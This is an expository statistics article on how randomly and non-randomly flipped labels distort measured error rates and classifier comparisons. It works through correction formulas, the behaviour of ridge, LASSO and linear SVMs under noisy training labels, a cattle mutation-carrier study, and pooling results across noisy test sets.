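# How wrong labels in test data distort comparisons between classifiers, and how to correct for them

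## How flipped labels change a measured error rate

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or tissue samples into tumour and healthy. Its builders fit it to a training set of labelled items, then score it on a test set of labelled items not used in the fitting. The usual score is the error rate, the share of test items on which the classifier's answer differs from the label. Some labels are wrong, which can distort this score. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* shows examples from widely used image collections, including a frog labelled "cat". Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, trace such errors to poor information, expert mistakes, classes on which experts disagree, and slips in data entry. They cite an estimate that around 5% of the entries in real-world databases contain encoding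 errors unless somebody takes special measures.

Every item has a true label, which is the class it belongs to, and a recorded label, which is the class given in the data set. A classifier's true error rate, e, is how often it disagrees with the true labels, and its measured error rate, m, is how often it disagrees with the recorded ones. Someone who has only the data set can compute m but not e. The flip rate, ρ (rho), is the probability that a recorded label differs from the true one.

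Suppose classifier A has a true error rate of 5% and classifier B has one of 8%, so B makes 60% more mistakes than A. If 20% of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, A's measured error rate is 23% and B's is 24.8%, which makes both classifiers look poor and almost equally accurate.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose the test set has 1,000 items, of which A gets 950 right and 50 wrong, and a fifth of the labels in each group are flipped. Among the 950 items A gets right, 190 have a wrong label and are counted as errors. Among the 50 it gets wrong, 10 have a wrong label. With only two classes, that label matches A's wrong answer, so these 10 mistakes are counted as correct and 40 remain. A's measured total is 190 + 40 = 230 errors, or 23%, of which only 40 are real mistakes. The same calculation for B, which gets 80 items wrong, gives 184 + 64 = 248 errors,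 or 24.8%.

In general, a classifier can disagree with a recorded label in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − ρ), or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)ρ. Adding the two gives

m = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the label's errors are independent of the classifier's, which is often not the case in practice. Angluin and Laird (1988) derived the relation in *Learning From Noisy Examples* while studying how a program could learn from faulty examples. Diochnos (2026) repeats the proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* and notes that it holds even when none of the competing classifiers is perfect.

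Flipped labels pull measured error rates towards 50%. They raise the rate of any classifier that does better than chance, as most do, and lower the rate of one that does worse. A perfect classifier, with e = 0, has a measured rate of exactly ρ, here 20%, and no classifier can expect a lower one. A coin toss, with e = ½, has a measured rate of ½ whatever the flip rate.

Flipped labels multiply the expected gap between two classifiers by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the true gap of 3 points between A and B is measured as 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, and at 40% it would be measured as 0.6 of a point. The factor comes from the items on which A and B give different answers, since all other items add the same amount to both tallies. Suppose both are wrong on 20 items, B alone is wrong on 60, and A alone is wrong on 30. With 20% of labels flipped, A agrees with the recorded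 label on 48 of the 60 items and B on 12. On the 30, B agrees 24 times and A 6 times. A therefore leads by 54 to 36, which is 18 items instead of the true 30. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same factor this way, writing it as 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a label is correct. The 20 shared mistakes don't enter the calculation, so the expected gap doesn't depend on whether A and B tend to fail on the same items.

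When ρ is below one half, 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the better classifier still gets the better score on average. Luck can put B ahead on any particular test set, however, and a smaller gap takes more items to detect. When ρ is exactly one half, every classifier scores 50% on average and the labels carry no information. Above one half, as Angluin and Laird observe, the labels are informative again, but about the opposite rule, so the better classifier would get the worse score.

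### Working backwards, and guessing ρ wrong

Solving for the true rate gives

e = (m − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

For A that is (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.05. This correction requires knowing how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) relies on this. It groups predictions by the classifier's confidence and estimates each group's true accuracy from its accuracy on flipped labels. The paper allows for k classes, with each wrong label equally likely to be any of the other k − 1. The factor 1 − 2ρ then becomes 1 − ρk/(k − 1), which is about 0.78 for ten classes and a 20% flip rate. The gap shrinks less than with two classes because a wrong label rarely matches the classifier's wrong answer.

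The weak point is that Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume the evaluator knows ρ, but in practice the evaluator often has to guess it. The table shows how various guesses affect A and B when the correct value is 20%.

| Guessed ρ | Estimated e for A | Estimated e for B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 1.8 |
| 15% | 11.4% | 14.0% | 2.6 |
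| 18% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 22% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 3.2 |
| 25% | −4.0% | −0.4% | 3.6 |

Near the correct value, each percentage point of error in ρ moves A's estimated error rate by about one and a half points, which is a lot when the rate being estimated is 5%. The estimated gap between the classifiers changes much less, and their order is the same in every row. If the flips are random, finding out which classifier is better doesn't require ρ, but showing that A stays under a 5% limit requires a nearly exact value.

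The last row contains negative error rates, which are impossible and suggest that the guessed flip rate ρ is too high. No classifier can expect to score below ρ, so the lowest measured rate among the competitors is an upper limit on ρ, give or take chance. Here that limit is 23%, so the guess of 25% was too high. Angluin and Laird used the same idea in a procedure that bounds the flip rate from the data alone. In the version that Diochnos presents, the procedure tries ¼, then ⅜, then 7/16 and so on, and stops when some rule disagrees with a fresh sample clearly less often than the current guess. With a true flip rate of 20% and a large sample, it would pass over ¼ and stop at ⅜. That bound is safe for planning how much training data to collect, but it can't be used to correct a score because it is higher than both measured rates. An audit sample, a small random subset of the items that somebody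 carefully relabels, is better for correcting scores.

### Flips that are not random

The formula holds for random flips, where every item has the same probability of being mislabelled, whatever its class or features. In Angluin and Laird's example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses contraband, or an innocent traveller is blamed for something another person hid in the bag, and the chance of such an error is the same for every traveller.

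With class-dependent flips, the probability that a label is wrong depends only on the true class. Frénay and Verleysen describe medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls. A biopsy may be too invasive or expensive for the controls, so they get a less accurate test, and more of their labels are wrong.

Item-dependent flips are more likely on some items than others, typically the ambiguous ones. The labels in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, come from radiologists' written reports, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites ambiguities in those reports as an unavoidable source of label errors.

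(The literature's own names for these are a trap. Frénay and Verleysen speak of labels "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", in the order above, while Diochnos files item-dependent flips under "noisy at random" and keeps the last name for errors that an adversary chooses.)

Class-dependent flips can reverse a ranking even when the average flip rate stays at 20%. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are positive, and 40% of the positives and none of the negatives have a wrong label. Suppose also that all of A's 50 mistakes are on negatives and all of B's 80 are on positives. The 200 wrong labels all count against A, and so do its 50 mistakes, for a measured error rate of 25%. For B, 32 of the 80 mistakes match the wrong recorded label and are not counted, so its total is 216, or 21.6%. B therefore measures more than three points better than A, although it is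 the worse classifier. This case is extreme, but classifiers differ in which class they favour, so milder versions should not be rare. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a formula that corrects the measured rates when both flip rates are known. It assigns each agreement and disagreement a penalty that depends on the recorded class, and in this example it gives 5% for A and 8% for B. When the two flip rates are equal, it reduces to the inversion above.

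Item-dependent flips cause problems by violating the second condition, independent errors, which requires the classifier's mistakes to be unrelated to the label's mistakes, given the true label. Random flips meet this condition as long as the classifier has never seen the recorded test labels. Ambiguous items violate it because whatever confuses the labeler is likely to confuse the classifier too. Suppose that 30 of A's 50 mistakes fall on flipped labels, compared with the 10 expected under independence. Those 30 are counted as correct, so A's measured rate drops to 19%, and the inversion returns a true rate of −1.7%. Lam and Stork derived bounds on the true rate for cases like this.

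Label errors can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. In the earlier example, suppose the labels are correct on 60% of the 60 items that only A gets right and on 90% of the 30 that only B gets right, as might happen if A's advantage lies in the hard cases. A then agrees with the labels on 39 of these 90 items and B on 51, so B appears better. Dorner and Hardt give the exact condition for such a reversal, and they consider it unusual for label errors to systematically favour the worse classifier. It is hard to say how unusual. Frénay and Kabán wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (2014) that it was not yet clear when each of the three kinds of flip is the most realistic.

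### Flipped training labels, and three methods that learn from them

Flipped test labels change only a classifier's measured score, whereas flipped training labels change the classifier itself and therefore its true error rate e. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the effect of training-label errors by flipping labels among 2,818 training items and testing on held-out ones. With 20% of training labels flipped evenly, a simple linear word-frequency classifier lost 6.9 points of accuracy, and a fine-tuned language encoder named Laya lost 3.4. When the flips instead swapped easily confused classes, the losses were 10.1 and 7.4 points. With 40% flipped evenly, they were 19.5 and 8.7 points. The simple classifier clearly lost more accuracy, but the smaller differences are less certain because each Laya figure comes from a single training run.

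Flips in a training set, unlike random flips in a test set, can change which classifier is better. If they pushed A's true rate from 5% to 9% and B's only from 8% to 8.5%, B would become the better classifier. On a test set with 20% random flips, the two would measure 25.4% and 25.1%, and the inversion would correctly return 9% and 8.5%. It could not recover the 5% that A would have had with clean training data. Whether one should want that rate is a separate question. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, consider it proper to train filters on naturally occurring labels, errors included, but see a problem in scoring filters against those same labels.

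By the formula for m, the rule with the lowest expected disagreement with randomly flipped labels also has the lowest true error rate. A learner that minimised its count of disagreements with the flipped training labels would therefore still find the best rule, given enough data. Diochnos shows that minimising this count is computationally intractable in general, even for some simple families of rules. Practical methods minimise something easier, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to them.

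Three such methods are LASSO, ridge regression and the linear support vector machine. All three give each feature a weight, w, and add up an item's weighted features plus a constant to get a score, s. With the two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. All three also penalise large weights, because a classifier with large weights can fit chance patterns in its training set. The user chooses a number, λ, that sets the strength of the penalty.

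LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) minimises the average of (y − s)² over the training items plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, |w|. The penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so LASSO selects features as it fits, giving a weight of exactly zero to any feature that would reduce the average error by less than it adds to the penalty.

Ridge regression minimises the same average of (y − s)², but adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, w². A weight of 2 adds four times as much to this penalty as a weight of 1, while a weight of 0.1 adds almost nothing. Ridge regression therefore shrinks large weights strongly but rarely sets any to zero, and it tends to spread weight across features that carry much the same information.

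The linear support vector machine (SVM) combines the squared-weight penalty of ridge regression with a different measure of error, the hinge loss, which is the larger of 0 and 1 − ys. The loss is zero for an item on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, and it rises linearly as the score moves the wrong way from there. Training an SVM means finding a boundary with a wide, ideally empty strip, the margin, between the two classes. Smaller weights give a wider margin, and each item inside the margin or on the wrong side of it adds to the loss.

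## LASSO, ridge regression and linear SVMs trained on flipped labels

Suppose LASSO, ridge regression and a linear SVM all learn from the same training set, and a fifth of its labels are flipped. The flips need not reduce each method's accuracy by the same amount, because the three methods use labels in different ways. The best method on flipped labels may therefore not be the best on clean ones. How much the losses differ depends mostly on the number of features per training item and the strength of the penalty.

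### What random flips do to the average label

If the classes are coded as +1 and −1 and each label is flipped with probability ρ, an item whose true label is +1 has a recorded label of (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ on average. For an item whose true label is −1, the average is −(1 − 2ρ). Random flips therefore multiply the average label by 1 − 2ρ, the same factor by which they shrink the gap between two measured error rates.

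Flipping labels shrinks the average of label times feature by the same factor, and a linear classifier learns from these averages. Suppose a feature averages 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, so that label times feature averages 2. With 20% of labels flipped, four fifths of the items contribute 2 on average and one fifth contribute −2, so the average falls to 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. The feature values don't change, but their link to the classes weakens by the same factor for every feature.

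### Ridge regression keeps its direction but gets noisier

Ridge regression penalises the squared error (y − s)². Since y² is always 1, this equals 1 + s² − 2ys, so the label matters only through the product ys. The weights equal a matrix, computed from the features and λ alone, times the averages of label times feature. If flips multiply all of those averages by 0.6, they also multiply every weight and the constant by 0.6. Every score shrinks to 60% of its old size and keeps its sign, so every classification stays the same. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives this argument and credits an earlier proof to Manwani and Sastry. Knowing ρ would not improve the classifications, since a correction would only multiply all the weights by 1/(1 − 2ρ).

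That result assumes unlimited training data. In a finite training set, some features line up with the flipped labels by chance, and ridge regression gives them weight. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive how much this matters when the items form two Gaussian clusters. On new items, the average score is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, as above. Part of the score's variance doesn't shrink, and that part grows with the ratio of features to training items.

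Their formulas can be applied to 5,000 training items, a penalty of λ = 0.1, and clusters whose centres are four standard deviations apart. Flipping 20% of the training labels then raises the true error rate from 2.3% to 2.9% with 50 features, and from 3.7% to 14.1% with 1,000 features. A larger penalty greatly reduces this error. With 1,000 features and the same share of labels flipped, the error rate falls to 3.0% as λ grows without limit.

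A strong penalty can do harm when some features vary much more than others, or when features are correlated. The best linear classifier then has to adjust its weights for the spread of the data, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) shows that too large a penalty can destroy this adjustment. The paper studies the case of more features than items. With clean labels, it finds no significant gain from raising the penalty beyond a certain point. With flipped labels and no penalty, the weights pick up an extra noise component unrelated to where the clusters lie. Even so, the paper's guarantees on accuracy change surprisingly little unless the clusters are very far apart.

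### LASSO drops features

With LASSO's penalty, the weights do not all shrink by the same factor. For example, if the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, LASSO gives each feature a weight of size |c| − λ/2 and the same sign as c, where c is the average of label times feature. The weight is zero if λ/2 is larger than |c|.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and three features have averages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. On clean labels, LASSO gives them weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. With 20% of the labels flipped, the averages fall to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.09, and the weights become 0.2, 0.08 and 0. LASSO has dropped the third feature, and the ratio of the first weight to the second has risen from 2 to 2.5. The direction of the weight vector has therefore changed, which would not have happened with ridge regression.

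In this idealised case the user could undo the change by also multiplying λ by 0.6, to 0.12, which gives weights of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.03, 60% of the clean ones. The user doesn't need to know ρ to choose λ. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, point out that the usual method, choosing λ by the measured error rate on held-out items with flipped labels, needs no correction when the flips are random.

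With few training items, though, a smaller λ makes LASSO keep useless features. In a set of 200 items, a feature unrelated to the class will typically have an average of about ±0.07 by chance, whether or not labels are flipped. A weak but useful feature whose average falls from 0.15 to 0.09 is then hard to tell from noise, so LASSO either drops it or keeps several useless features along with it.

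### Why a linear SVM can turn

An SVM's hinge loss is sensitive to flips in a way that squared error is not. If a positive item has score s and its label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected loss for s between −1 and 1 is 1 − (1 − 2ρ)s, which is the clean loss with a gentler slope. Above 1, the clean loss is zero, but the expected loss with flips is ρ(1 + s), which rises with s. Flips therefore penalize high scores, most heavily for the items that were easiest to classify.

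This can turn the boundary. A version of an example by Long and Servedio (2010) has two features, no constant, and only positive items. A quarter of the items have the feature values (1, 0), a quarter have (0.05, 0.25), and half have (0.05, −0.05). Weights of 20 and 0 give scores of 20, 1 and 1, so every item is on the correct side and the hinge loss is zero. If 10% of the labels in each group are flipped, a tenth of the items with a score of 20 have a loss of 21 each, and the average loss over all items is 0.675. Weights of 1 and 3.8 give scores of 1, 1 and −0.14 and a lower average loss of 0.656, so an SVM trained with no penalty ends up with these weights and misclassifies half of the items.

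(The example depends on leaving out the constant. With one, the SVM could simply call everything positive.)

Van Rooyen and colleagues simulated an example of this type with 800 training items and an SVM with almost no penalty. Over 125 runs, its average true error rate was 0% when the training labels were clean, 15% when a tenth of them were flipped and 42% when four tenths were flipped. The results varied a lot from run to run.

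The same paper gives a condition under which the SVM is safe from flipped labels. In the form of the objective used here, λ must be at least half the squared length of the longest feature vector in the data. The weights are then so small that every score is between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss is just 1 − ys. The label affects the loss only through ys, as in ridge regression, so flips again shrink all the weights by the same factor. Long and Servedio showed that an absolute-value penalty like LASSO's doesn't give this protection.

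Such a strong penalty leaves a simple classifier whose weights are proportional to the averages of label times feature. It ignores correlations between features, which can increase the error more than the flipped labels do. Van Rooyen and colleagues compared this classifier, which they describe using the "unhinged" loss, with a standard SVM on several real data sets. On one data set, the SVM's true error rate was 5% when trained on clean labels, 15% with 10% of labels flipped and 21% with 20% flipped. The simple classifier's was 19% both with clean labels and with 20% flipped, so it was worse than the SVM until the flip rate reached 20%. On another data set, both made no errors when trained on clean labels, but with 20% flipped the SVM had a 19% error rate and the simple classifier still made no errors.

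Researchers are still proposing changes to the loss itself. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) caps the loss, so that training items far on the wrong side of the boundary, as many flipped items are, do not affect where the boundary lies. But a capped loss can have several local minima, and the paper's algorithm is guaranteed only to reach one of them, and only if it converges.

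*Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) studies an SVM that allows no training errors, on data with far more features than items. Outliers in one class shift the SVM's constant term, while matching outliers in both classes cancel out and leave the rule unchanged. These results apply better to faulty measurements than to wrong labels, whether the flips are random or class-dependent. Nakayama assumes that outliers deviate in directions unrelated to the difference between the classes, but a flipped item deviates along that difference.

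### Two clusters with 2,000 features

Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi (2023), in *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification*, analyse ridge regression and LASSO when features far outnumber training items. Their base setting has 200 training items with 2,000 features each, and 20% of the labels in each class are wrong. The items of each class scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of 2 in every feature. The two centres typically differ by only about 0.6 in each feature, so no single feature separates the classes well. The differences add up over 2,000 features, however, and a classifier built from the true centres would almost never make a mistake.

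With ten times as many features as items, a linear classifier can fit all 200 labels exactly, including the 40 wrong ones. The paper's formula for ridge regression gives a true error rate of 3.6% as the penalty approaches zero, compared with practically zero for clean labels. A very large penalty reduces the error rate with flipped labels to far below one in a million.

This happens because fitting wrong labels takes large weights. Modest weights along one direction, from one class centre to the other, fit all 160 correctly labelled items at once. A wrong label conflicts with that direction, so the classifier can fit it only by using random variation in that item's features. In the paper's analysis, the vectors that carry the class signal have a squared length of about 2,080 in the base setting, compared with 40 for the random vector that stands in for the wrong labels. A strong penalty on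 large weights therefore favours fitting the signal and leaving the wrong labels unfitted. Akhtiamov and colleagues conclude, informally, that a sufficiently large penalty can cancel the effect of any flip rate below one half, if there are many features and the feature noise is small enough.

The model's assumptions somewhat favour this conclusion. All features have the same noise and are independent of each other, so the direction from one class centre to the other is also the best possible direction, and a strong penalty does no harm. Choosing the penalty would be harder with the correlated features that Tsigler and colleagues allow for.

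When Akhtiamov and colleagues lowered the feature noise from 2 to 0.5 and kept the rest of the base setting, LASSO found a classifier with only 18 non-zero weights out of 2,000 and a true error rate of 0.0003. This is surprising because the centres differ in all 2,000 features, so there is no short list of relevant ones to find. With a large penalty, LASSO roughly keeps the features on which the centres differ most.

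They also found that more flips made it harder to get a classifier with few weights. This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which LASSO dropped more features after the flips. The amount of data probably explains the difference. With unlimited data, flips only weaken the useful features. With 200 items and 2,000 features, LASSO can also use extra features to fit the 40 wrong labels.

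Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that with clean labels and two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, squared error with a well-chosen ridge penalty has the lowest error rate of a broad family of smooth losses. Ridge regression therefore has an advantage in that setting even before any labels are flipped, though the result does not cover LASSO.

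### Which methods still approach the best classifier

Cannings and colleagues compare a method's true error rate with that of the best possible classifier as the flipped training set grows without limit. The best possible classifier knows the exact probability of each class for every item. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and the SVM with a Gaussian kernel (often called a radial SVM), still reach its error rate under random flips with ρ below one half. Nearest neighbours gives a new item the majority label among the most similar training items, and the radial SVM can draw a curved boundary.

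Cannings and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to earlier papers, which had concluded that SVMs do badly with flipped labels. I think the two claims mostly concern different kinds of SVM. A linear SVM fails on the Long and Servedio example because no straight boundary keeps the loss low on all the items at once. A method flexible enough to fit each region separately only has to match the majority label in each region, and random flips at a rate below one half don't change the majority. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove a similar result.

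Flipped labels make these methods learn more slowly. For nearest neighbours, the part of the error that comes from chance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate ρ of 20%. Using more neighbours offsets some of this increase. With five features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess over the best possible error rate is, in theory, 1.22 times its clean-label value. If flips depend on the item, so that ambiguous items tend to get the label of the class they look more like, this ratio can fall to 0.92, which means the flips help.

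Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that estimates a centre for each class and a shared spread, does not recover from random flips. Its boundary keeps the right direction but is in the wrong place, unless the classes are equally common or the position happens to be right by coincidence. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of items belong to one class, 30% of the labels are wrong, and the best possible error rate is 7.0%. The formula for unlimited data gives linear discriminant analysis an error rate of 8.6%, and the method misses 84% of the smaller class, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

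Flips mix the two classes, so the centres that linear discriminant analysis estimates move closer together, in this example from 2 standard deviations apart to about 0.3. The method then treats the features as weak evidence and relies too heavily on one class being more common than the other. The flips also make the classes look more equally common than they are, which pushes the boundary the other way, but not far enough. In ridge regression, flips shrink the weights and the constant by the same factor, so the boundary stays where it was, even if it was badly placed. In the same example, ridge regression with a tiny penalty would have an error rate of about 9% at any flip rate below one half, including zero, which is worse than linear discriminant analysis with 30% of its labels wrong.

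### Finding mutation carriers among 3,116 cattle

In *The effect of mislabeled phenotypic status on the identification of mutation-carriers*, Biffani, Pausch and colleagues (2017) tested how well several methods identified cattle carrying a harmful recessive mutation linked to stillbirth and calf deaths. They used real genetic data on 3,116 Fleckvieh cattle, of which 126 (4%) were carriers. The methods used 1,512 genetic markers on the same chromosome as the mutation.

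The study used 70% of the animals for training and 30% for testing, with ten different splits per flip rate. In the training part, carrier status was flipped at random at ten rates from 0% to 20%, and each method was tuned by cross-validation on the flipped labels. The methods were then scored against the original carrier status of the test animals, so the results are estimates of true error rates.

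The methods were LASSO, a linear SVM, a radial SVM, nearest neighbours and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Ridge regression was not included. The LASSO used logistic loss instead of squared error, so the calculation above applies to it only loosely. Each cell below gives the total error rate and then the share of carriers the method missed, both in percent.

| Labels flipped | LASSO | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
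|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 / 0 | 0.0 / 0 | 0.5 / 12 | 1.1 / 28 | 4.0 / 100 |
| 1% | 0.3 / 10 | 2.2 / 42 | 0.3 / 4 | 2.2 / 55 | 3.7 / 100 |
| 2.5% | 0.8 / 17 | 2.6 / 54 | 0.2 / 4 | 2.4 / 59 | 4.2 / 100 |
| 5% | 1.0 / 11 | 3.5 / 72 | 0.5 / 13 | 3.0 / 70 | 3.4 / 91 |
| 7.5% | 0.8 / 13 | 3.5 / 81 | 0.3 / 4 | 3.2 / 79 | 3.4 / 100 |
| 10% | 0.5 / 9 | 4.7 / 97 | 0.5 / 8 | 4.1 / 93 | 3.4 / 81 |
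| 12.5% | 0.8 / 17 | 5.0 / 100 | 0.6 / 9 | 4.8 / 79 | 4.8 / 88 |
| 15% | 2.1 / 50 | 4.2 / 100 | 1.8 / 30 | 4.2 / 96 | 4.2 / 100 |
| 17.5% | 1.4 / 29 | 3.9 / 100 | 1.9 / 44 | 3.9 / 98 | 4.8 / 100 |
| 20% | 1.1 / 24 | 4.7 / 100 | 0.6 / 13 | 4.9 / 88 | 3.4 / 95 |

LASSO and the linear SVM both made no errors when trained on clean labels, but flipping labels created a real difference between them. With 1% of labels flipped, the linear SVM missed 42% of the carriers, and at flip rates of 12.5% and above it missed all of them. LASSO found more than four fifths of the carriers at every flip rate up to 12.5%.

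Little of this shows in the total error rate. A program that called every animal a non-carrier would be wrong on only about 4% of them, and the linear SVM fails in this way at the highest flip rate, where its total error is 4.7%. Its balanced error there is 50%, the same as random guessing, compared with 12% for LASSO.

Random flips are especially damaging when one class is rare. At a 20% flip rate, a training set of about 2,180 animals has some 70 correctly labelled carriers and about 420 non-carriers recorded as carriers, so only one in seven recorded carriers is actually a carrier.

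It is less clear why flipped labels hurt the linear SVM so much more than LASSO. The mutation is at one spot on the chromosome, so a few nearby markers probably carry most of the information, which suits LASSO because it selects features. That doesn't explain why the radial SVM, which uses all the markers, did as well as LASSO. Biffani and colleagues suggest that its ability to fit non-linear patterns helped. The contrast between the two SVMs also fits the theory that the radial SVM is robust to flipped labels given enough data, and the linear one only under a strong penalty. With 4% carriers a strong penalty doesn't help, because the output of a linear SVM with very small weights depends almost entirely on its constant term, and it classifies every animal as a non-carrier.

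The smaller differences in the table are not very reliable. The published figures for LASSO and the two SVMs appear to come from a single test set rather than from averages over ten splits, because every one of them matches whole-number counts from 623 animals, a fifth of the herd, with between 18 and 31 carriers. LASSO's jump to 50% at a 15% flip rate would then be 13 missed carriers out of 26. The number of carriers also differs between methods at the same flip rate, so the methods were apparently tested on different animals. LASSO and the radial SVM differ by only a few animals in either direction. The gap between LASSO and the linear SVM is far larger. At a 10% flip rate, LASSO missed 2 carriers out of 22 and the linear SVM missed 29 out of 30.

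Scoring against the original status made a large difference. If a fifth of the test labels had also been wrong, LASSO's total error rate would have measured as 20.7% instead of 1.1%, and the linear SVM's as 22.8% instead of 4.7%. The share of missed carriers would have been misleading, because about 86% of the recorded carriers in the test set would have been non-carriers, and a perfect classifier would have appeared to miss all of them.

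## Three classifiers compared on twelve data sets, four of them with flipped labels

The cattle study scored every method against the animals' original carrier status, so its test labels were clean. Researchers can seldom be sure of this, and they often compare methods on several data sets whose labels differ in quality. This example uses invented round numbers to show how flipped test labels affect such a comparison.

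Suppose a researcher tests ridge regression, a linear SVM and LASSO on twelve two-class data sets with 1,000 test items each. On every data set the true error rates are 10% for ridge, 12% for the SVM and 15% for LASSO. Eight data sets have correct test labels, and in the other four, random flips have made 30% of the test labels wrong. All the training labels are correct for now.

| Error rate | Ridge | SVM | LASSO |
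|---|---|---|---|
| True, on every data set | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Measured on the eight clean sets | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Measured on the four noisy sets | 34% | 34.8% | 36% |
| Measured, average of all twelve | 18% | 19.6% | 22% |

On the four data sets with flipped labels, the flips raise the lowest possible measured error to 30% and multiply the differences between classifiers by 0.4. Ridge's lead over LASSO falls from 5 points to 2, and its lead over the SVM falls from 2 points to 0.8. A reader who saw only these data sets would probably conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

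Averaged over all twelve sets, ridge's error rate is 4 points lower than LASSO's, close to the true difference of 5. The ratio of their error rates is distorted more. LASSO's true error rate is 50% higher than ridge's, but the measured rates of 36% and 34% on the noisy sets make it look only 6% higher, and the twelve-set averages make it look 22% higher. The flips add many false errors to both rates, which brings their ratio closer to 1. They also give the four noisy sets too much influence on the averages. For ridge, these sets contribute 136 of the 216 percentage points that are summed to get the average. Computing the ratio on each data set first, and then taking the geometric mean of the twelve ratios, reduces that influence and puts LASSO's error rate 34% above ridge's.

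### Ridge against the SVM, item by item

A paired comparison uses only the items on which two classifiers give different answers. Suppose ridge and the SVM differ on 80 of the 1,000 items in each data set, with ridge right on 50 and the SVM right on 30. Both are wrong on another 70 items, which gives ridge its 100 errors and the SVM its 120. If the two were equally good, the 80 items would split about evenly, and chance would typically give one of them a lead of about √80, or 8.9 items. Ridge's lead of 20, divided by 8.9, gives a z-score of 2.24. Researchers usually call a z-score significant when it exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which happens about 5% of the time when the classifiers are equally good. McNemar's test, a standard test for two classifiers on one test set, is essentially this calculation.

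*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) recommends pairing because it removes the variation caused by some items being harder than others. In this example, comparing the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets would give a z-score of only 1.43 on a clean data set.

On a noisy set, ridge agrees with the recorded label on 35 of the 50 items that it gets right and on 9 of the 30 that it gets wrong, for a total of 44. The SVM gets the other 36. Ridge's expected lead has dropped to 8, but the chance variation is still 8.9 items, because flipping labels doesn't change the classifiers' answers and they still differ on the same 80 items. The z-score falls to 0.89. (Without pairing it would be 0.38.)

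A z-score grows with the square root of the number of test items. To make up for a factor of 1 − 2ρ, the researcher therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many items, which is 6.25 times as many at a flip rate of 30%. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a clean test set needs about 1,600 items, and one with 30% of its labels flipped needs about 9,800. The multiple rises steeply as the flip rate approaches one half, from 2.8 at 20% to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

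If unlabelled items are plentiful, a researcher with money for extra labels can either label new items or relabel the old ones. Three independent labels per item, combined by majority vote, lower the flip rate from 30% to 21.6%. An item labelled this way gives as much information about the comparison as 0.32 of an item with a clean label. Three new items with one label each give 0.16 apiece, or 0.48 in total, so labelling new items is the better use of the money. Dorner and Hardt prove more generally that the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to spend the whole budget on single labels for more items.

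### Keeping, dropping or weighting the noisy sets

The researcher can pool the paired differences from the twelve data sets in several ways. Ridge's true lead over the SVM is 2 points. For each method, the table gives the expected estimate of that lead and the estimate's standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error.

| Method of pooling | Estimated lead | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
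| All twelve sets, raw | 1.6 points | 0.26 | 6.2 |
| Eight clean sets only | 2.0 points | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| All twelve, differences weighted by 1 − 2ρ | 2.0 points | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| All twelve, each corrected for flips, then averaged equally | 2.0 points | 0.43 | 4.7 |

Raw pooling adds up the leads, 20 items from each clean set and 8 from each noisy one, for a total of 192. The classifiers differ on 960 items across the twelve sets, and 192/√960 is 6.2. Dropping the noisy sets leaves a lead of 160 on 640 such items, and 160/√640 is 6.3, a slightly stronger result from a third less data. With four noisy sets out of twelve, raw pooling gives a stronger result than dropping them if their flip rate is below about 27%.

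The best method multiplies each noisy set's differences by 0.4 before adding them to the rest. This is only slightly better than dropping the noisy sets, because each provides 0.4² = 0.16 as much information as a clean set, and all four together provide 0.64 as much. The weights don't need to be exact, since the z-score would still be 6.5 if the researcher wrongly believed that the flip rate was 20% or 40%.

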